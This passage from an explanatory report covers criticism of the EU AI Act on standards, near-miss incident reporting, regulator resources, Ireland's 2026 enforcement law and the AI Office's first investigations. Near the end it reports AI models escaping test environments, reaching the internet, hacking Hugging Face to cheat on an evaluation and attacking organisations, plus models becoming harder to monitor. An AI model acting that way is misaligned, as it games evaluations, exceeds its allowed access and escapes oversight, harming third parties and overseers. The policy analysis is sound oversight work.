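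That fixed the definition, but the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so somebody must still make the harder choices about which metrics and test data to use and how many errors to accept. In the fraud example, those choices determine how many honest claimants come under suspicion. Standards bodies will make many of these choices, which is why Shrishak wrote that the standards would be as important as the Act itself.

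Shrishak and other campaigners doubted that the standards bodies had the expertise or the incentive to protect fundamental rights. The Commission's request said the public interest should "take a prominent role". He asked how the Commission would check this when some participants had business models that might not serve the public interest. This is an argument about incentives, and he did not show that industry had distorted a particular standard.

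Shrishak did not ask the Commission to abandon standards, and there is a good case for them. Engineers can specify tests in more detail than legislators can, and can revise them without reopening the law. Standards also give small companies a clear target and regulators something definite to check. Without them, each provider would interpret "appropriate" for itself, which would make self-assessment even weaker.

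But standards can also let more companies assess themselves. In their 2022 letter, he and Ryan noted that providers of biometric systems, the only group in Annex III that might need an outside assessor, could assess themselves once harmonised standards existed. The final Act keeps this option for providers that apply the standards, which industry helps draft.

The standards have also been slow to arrive. Before the 2026 amendment passed, the Spanish AI regulator AESIA listed the one on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, as still under development. The European Commission had first proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools, which would have given the standards bodies some influence over that timing. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start even if the standards are not ready.

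### Learning from near misses

The draft Act required a provider to report a serious incident once it had established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In the 2022 letter, Shrishak and Ryan warned that providers could avoid reporting by attributing an incident to something else, especially when the AI was one part of a larger system. They wanted the law to require a report of any incident or malfunction in a system that included AI, including near misses that would have been serious incidents in slightly different circumstances.

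In *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 2023, Shrishak argued that efforts to catalogue AI incidents depend on press reports, and so record harm after it has happened. Developers and the organisations that use their systems often know how somebody prevented a serious incident, but they have little reason to tell anyone. He proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting scheme modelled on aviation's. He returned to the subject that July in a Euractiv article, *Prevent, rather than only report, serious AI incidents*.

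This proposal differed from the one in the 2022 letter, which would have made near-miss reports compulsory. He had good reason for the change, because a company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an authority that may punish it for them.

His description of the databases is mostly right. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites him for the point that the databases do not track near misses. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), the best known one, the AI Incident Database, does include potential and near harms. But outsiders supply much of its material, and they rarely hear about a failure that a company caught before release.

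The American model he had in mind is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics use to report hazards and their own mistakes. The reports go to NASA, which removes identifying details, looks for patterns and warns the industry about dangers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Wei and Heim, researchers who have studied incident reporting in several industries, call the system the "gold standard" for voluntary schemes run by a body other than the regulator. They think people trust it largely because NASA has no power over airlines.

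### What the EU requires instead

Under Article 73 of the Act, by contrast, reporting is compulsory, and the reports go to the market surveillance authority, which can order a company to correct or withdraw its product. A "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to Latham & Watkins, providers normally have 15 days to report, but 10 if someone may have died and two for a widespread infringement. Providers do not have to report near misses, because the harm did not happen.

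Providers must report serious incidents only for high-risk systems. A provider that decides its system is not high-risk therefore does not have to report them, unless an authority corrects the classification.

The causal test that Shrishak criticised remains in the final Act. In its September draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) listed misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents, but only where they caused, or were likely to have caused, one of the serious harms. Rights violations would count only if they were serious and affected many people, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). If a hiring tool unfairly rejected a single applicant, the case would probably not be reported.

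An article in Tech Policy Press identified another gap in the draft, which Shrishak had anticipated in his 2021 letter about interacting systems. Some harms arise when several systems react to one another, as trading programs did in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when the market briefly lost nearly a trillion dollars in value. In such cases, each provider could truthfully say that its own system had worked as designed.

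The Code of Practice details the separate duty to report serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signatories to its safety and security chapter agree to send a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model. Signatories must also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. This requirement is closer to Shrishak's idea than anything in Article 73, but it applies only after a serious incident has occurred.

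Industry wants reporting duties to stay narrow. BSA, a software trade association, told the Commission that if companies had to report "every time an AI model hiccups", the system would become noisy and worse at spotting serious incidents. This is a fair objection to the 2022 proposal for compulsory reports of every malfunction, but a weaker one to a voluntary scheme. A voluntary scheme would still need people to sort through the reports.

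### Does the aviation comparison work?

The best test of Shrishak's analogy is *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which compares reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established systems, so their study is better evidence about how to design a reporting system than about whether one would succeed for AI.

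They found that few systems succeed in both helping an industry learn and holding companies accountable. Learning calls for confidentiality and protection from punishment, while accountability calls for disclosure and penalties. They suggest separate systems for the two aims and cite Shrishak's proposal as an example of one built for learning. On this view, his scheme would complement Article 73, and neither could replace the other.

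Aviation also shows that high reporting rates are possible. One study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. But a bird strike is easy to recognise. Discrimination and manipulation, which Shrishak's article gave as examples of AI harms, may become visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions. It is unclear what would count as a near miss in such a case, or who would notice it.

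Wei and Heim's pesticide example may be a closer match for those harms. Pesticides injure people far from the manufacturer, so reports come from farm workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories and poison control centres. Knowledge of AI failures is similarly spread among developers, the companies that use their products and the people affected, so a confidential channel for developers would miss much of it.

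The incentives are also different, because reporting a mistake may save a pilot's licence, while an AI engineer usually has no licence to lose. The engineer's employer may also care more about lawsuits and trade secrets than about a regulator's fine. The Future Society's (2026) report on discussions in Athens about preparing for serious AI incidents lists encouraging disclosure as an unsolved problem. The EU would also need an equivalent of NASA, since the AI Office and the market surveillance authorities both have enforcement powers that could discourage companies from confiding in them.

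## Does he think regulators can enforce the Act?

Shrishak thinks regulators could enforce the Act, but only with more money, technical staff and independence than governments have so far been willing to give them. He first made this case in Brussels while the Act was still a draft. Since 2024 he has made it mainly in Dublin, where the government had to decide who would enforce the Act in Ireland.

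### Four requests from 2022

In their February 2022 letter, he and Ryan asked the Commission for stronger enforcement after products reach the market, checks that go beyond self-assessment, legal standing for people who complain, and more power for market surveillance authorities.

They expected these authorities to struggle. AI systems are opaque, so it was unclear how an official would investigate manipulation or bias, and people with the skills to do it would be hard to recruit. The Commission had estimated that each member state might need one to 25 full-time staff. ICCL called this far too few, given Europe's experience with the GDPR. It also feared that non-EU companies would appoint their legal representative in whichever country had the weakest regulator.

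That last fear is based on the GDPR, under which the authority in the country of a company's main EU base leads cross-border cases. Ireland's slowness therefore affected people across Europe. The AI Act follows product safety law instead, so a national authority can generally act against a system sold in its own country, wherever the provider has its representative. This limits the damage one weak regulator can do, but it means every country needs a competent one.

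The final Act came closer to granting the request for more power than any of the other three. The draft had authorities ask providers for access, for example through a software interface. ICCL wanted authorities to have the powers that inspectors have over other products, including unannounced inspections and reverse engineering, and to be able to use them remotely. Article 74 of the final Act lets authorities do both remotely. Ireland's 2026 law also gives its authorities the product-safety powers, according to the explanatory memorandum from the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2026).

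The Act gives complainants fewer rights than ICCL had asked for. ICCL wanted rules like those in the GDPR that would require authorities to act on a complaint within a set time, give the complainant standing in the case, and let people take companies to court. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority and requires the authority to take the complaint into account, but it sets no deadline and gives the complainant no formal role afterwards. The Act also gives individuals no general right to sue a provider, although consumer organisations can bring collective actions. If an authority ignores a benefits claimant's complaint about an unfair algorithm, the claimant will probably have to rely on data protection or equality law.

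Shrishak and Ryan had suggested an EU-level body of experts to support national authorities with enforcement after sale. The Act provides for a scientific panel whose members can do this. It also requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, but doesn't specify how much. The request to move beyond self-assessment largely failed, except that some exempt systems must be registered.

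In October 2023, near the end of the negotiations, Shrishak wrote again about regulators' resources in an op-ed for Euractiv. He asked readers to imagine being a key regulator with "scarce resources" and tied hands. He warned that enforcing the law would be a struggle unless the negotiators strengthened the regulators.

Some regulators agreed. In April 2024 Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, told a conference that his agency was not ready because it lacked money, skills and people, according to IAPP (2024). Pinto (2025) found in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* that some member states had still not formally designated their authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026)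 in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Who should enforce the Act in Ireland?

Ireland hosts the European operations of many large technology companies, so its choice of regulators matters beyond its borders. Shrishak proposed a regulatory structure in ICCL's *Submission to the Irish Government on AI Act Implementation* in July 2024. He wrote that Ireland was losing credibility as a technology regulator because of its "lethargic enforcement" of the GDPR, and that the AI Act was a chance to start again.

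He wanted a central authority and existing regulators to share enforcement. Regulators that already checked products such as medical devices would also check the AI in them, and a financial regulator would handle credit scoring. Most other high-risk systems, and all prohibited ones, would go to a central authority such as the Data Protection Commission (DPC). That authority would employ enough technical experts to help the other regulators, which could also call on a pool of outside experts with no conflicts of interest. He asked for an "investigative and sceptical" culture, and for separate staff to run the sandboxes so that they would not take people away from enforcement.

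His choice of the DPC is a little surprising, since he was criticising its enforcement of the GDPR. It did have experience with fundamental rights and large technology companies. But if the problem with the GDPR was a reluctance to confront those companies, giving the same body more work would not solve it.

The Irish government published a list of authorities in March 2025 without saying which of them would enforce the prohibitions. On 3 July, in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*, Shrishak (2025) asked the enterprise minister, Peter Burke, to name the enforcing authorities before the EU's 2 August deadline. ICCL had obtained an unredacted copy of a lawsuit against TikTok by a group of American state attorneys general, and believed the evidence showed TikTok's recommender systems harming children in ways the Act prohibits. But ICCL could not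 file a complaint until it knew which authority was competent to receive one.

Two weeks later, ICCL published a survey of the Irish bodies that protect fundamental rights. Nine of them, including the Ombudsman for Children, were due to receive new powers under the Act in August 2026. None of the seven that replied had received extra resources for this, or any sign that they soon would, according to the Law Society Gazette's *‘More resources needed for AI regulators’* (2025). The government had told some of them it did not intend to provide any. Shrishak said that, as far as ICCL knew, only the DPC had the necessary technical knowledge of AI.

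The survey was small, ICCL had an interest in the result, and the bodies had a year left before their powers began. Even so, the survey is more specific than most claims about underfunding. The Law Society Gazette's *AI office should be independent* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, one of the nine bodies, told a parliamentary committee that it needed ring-fenced funding over several years.

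ICCL gave evidence at the same hearing. The government planned to put a national AI office inside the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment. Shrishak and ICCL's director, Joe O'Brien, wanted an independent body like the DPC, with its own commissioner, budget and technical experts, according to RTÉ's *Call for national AI office to be independent of government*. Independence matters because the department's job includes attracting the companies the regulators would supervise. ICCL also wanted a public register of the algorithmic systems public bodies use.

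### What the 2026 Irish law created

The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 includes both the distributed model the government wanted and the independent office ICCL wanted. It became law on 21 July, about a month after the government published the bill, and parliament made no amendments, according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026). It came into operation on 31 July, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

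The law set up the AI Office of Ireland as an independent statutory body with a board of seven. Its first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council, which regulates doctors. But existing regulators do the investigating and fining. The Office is not a market surveillance authority, and its influence over those regulators is "coordinative, advisory, and reputational", according to the law firm William Fry. Ireland has 15 competent authorities in all, as The Irish Times (2026) noted in an editorial.

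The government argues that this model uses regulatory experience Ireland already has. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) says the Office will promote consistency, support joint investigations and give the other authorities access to technical expertise. These authorities can start with compliance notices and move on to bans, seizures, fines and prosecution.

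This argument is reasonable, and ICCL had accepted much of it for products and finance. A central bank that already inspects lenders is better placed to examine a credit-scoring system than a new office with no knowledge of lending. The model works less well for technology that doesn't belong to any one sector, such as a chatbot that manipulates vulnerable people. It also divides scarce experts among many authorities. Even with 25 people, the top of the Commission's 2021 estimate, Ireland's 15 authorities would have averaged fewer than two each.

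Shrishak therefore got the independence he argued for, but not the central enforcer. There is less evidence about money and staff. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (2026) has provisions on staff, consultants and funding, and makes the chief executive answer to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The department's announcement of the Office gave no budget or staff numbers. It listed driving "AI innovation and adoption" among the Office's functions, which may not encourage the sceptical culture Shrishak asked for.

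### The EU AI Office's first investigations

Since August 2026, the EU AI Office has had full enforcement powers over general-purpose models, including the power to have a model taken off the market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

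The Office has a small staff. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, the German MEP Voss (2024) counted about 85 people there in December 2024, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on implementing the Act. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people just before the new powers took effect. A *New York Times* article that September put the AI safety unit at about 40. These figures may not cover the same people, so they are a poor guide to how fast the Office has grown.

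The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce them. It asked providers of the most capable models additional questions about their systemic-risk duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, writes that the Office had previously been very cooperative and now expected companies to have used that time to prepare.

Its first big test came from two incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent the companies requests for information,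 according to a summary of Euronews' reporting in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

By November, the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

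On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So by early December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company or fined them.

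The Act may not cover the incidents under investigation, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts doubted in October that the Act reaches that far. If the experts are right, the AI Office couldn't fine a company for a model that escaped before release, even if it had enough engineers. Shrishak's argument about resources doesn't address this problem.

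Others have criticised the pace of enforcement. According to Gao, the MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and he urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Voss said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The same issue summarises the *New York Times* article, which found that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement.

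Sending the first requests three weeks after gaining new powers is not slow for a public authority, and opening a formal investigation within five months would not be either. Benifei's complaint is harder to answer, because an authority that depends on companies to disclose their own failures will learn of some failures late or not at all. Similarly, The Future Society and two other organisations wrote in a November open letter that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU should build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Their argument resembles what Shrishak had been saying about self-assessment since 2022, but it concerns the most powerful models.

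### The Digital Omnibus and the pressure to simplify

While the AI Office was preparing to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems by a year or more. Their amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendment did not delay the existing prohibitions or the duties for general-purpose models.

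The same law put the AI Office in charge of AI systems in very large online platforms, such as TikTok, so the complaint that ICCL could not file in Dublin in July 2025 would now probably go to Brussels. Here the Omnibus helps with problems Shrishak had raised, because complainants no longer depend on the country where a platform has its headquarters and the EU can concentrate its experts in one place. But it also gives a small office more companies' products to supervise.

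Shrishak's main concern in late 2025 was whose advice the Commission was taking. He and Abeba Birhane, who leads an AI accountability laboratory at Trinity College Dublin, accused it of relying on the views of American technology executives. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025), they objected to an official strategy's instruction that organisations consider AI as a potential solution whenever they make strategic decisions. They also reported that the Commission's internal generative AI project would cost about €7 million over three years and relied on cloud contracts under which the Commission had paid Amazon and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024.

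The article, published on 17 November, supported a letter from scientists to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In May 2025 she had said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that more than 70 scientists at first asked her to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence. More than 200 had signed by 17 November.

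Two days later, the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Shrishak and Birhane had not discussed it, and their article doesn't show that executives' forecasts led to the delay. Their advice to get independent evidence was sound, because companies that sell AI profit from high expectations of it. But they were too quick to dismiss the forecasts as "unscientific". Within a year, AI agents were breaking into other organisations' computers during tests. Rapid progress therefore looks like a reason for stronger enforcement, regardless of who predicted it.

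Supporters of simplification can argue that lawmakers wrote parts of the Act in a hurry, but that is mainly a reason to revise the rules on general-purpose models, which the Omnibus left in force. Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter at the Commission, has said that the arrival of ChatGPT put negotiators under "enormous time pressure", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements, most of which the Commission had already published in draft by April 2021.

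A better argument for the delay is that enforcing the high-risk duties from August 2026, as originally planned, would have been difficult in much of the EU. The technical standards were late, as were many national authorities. Ireland's AI Office was only just opening at that point.

That explanation also supports Shrishak's complaint, because governments had known about the deadline for two years. The extra time will improve enforcement only if governments use it to hire and train people.
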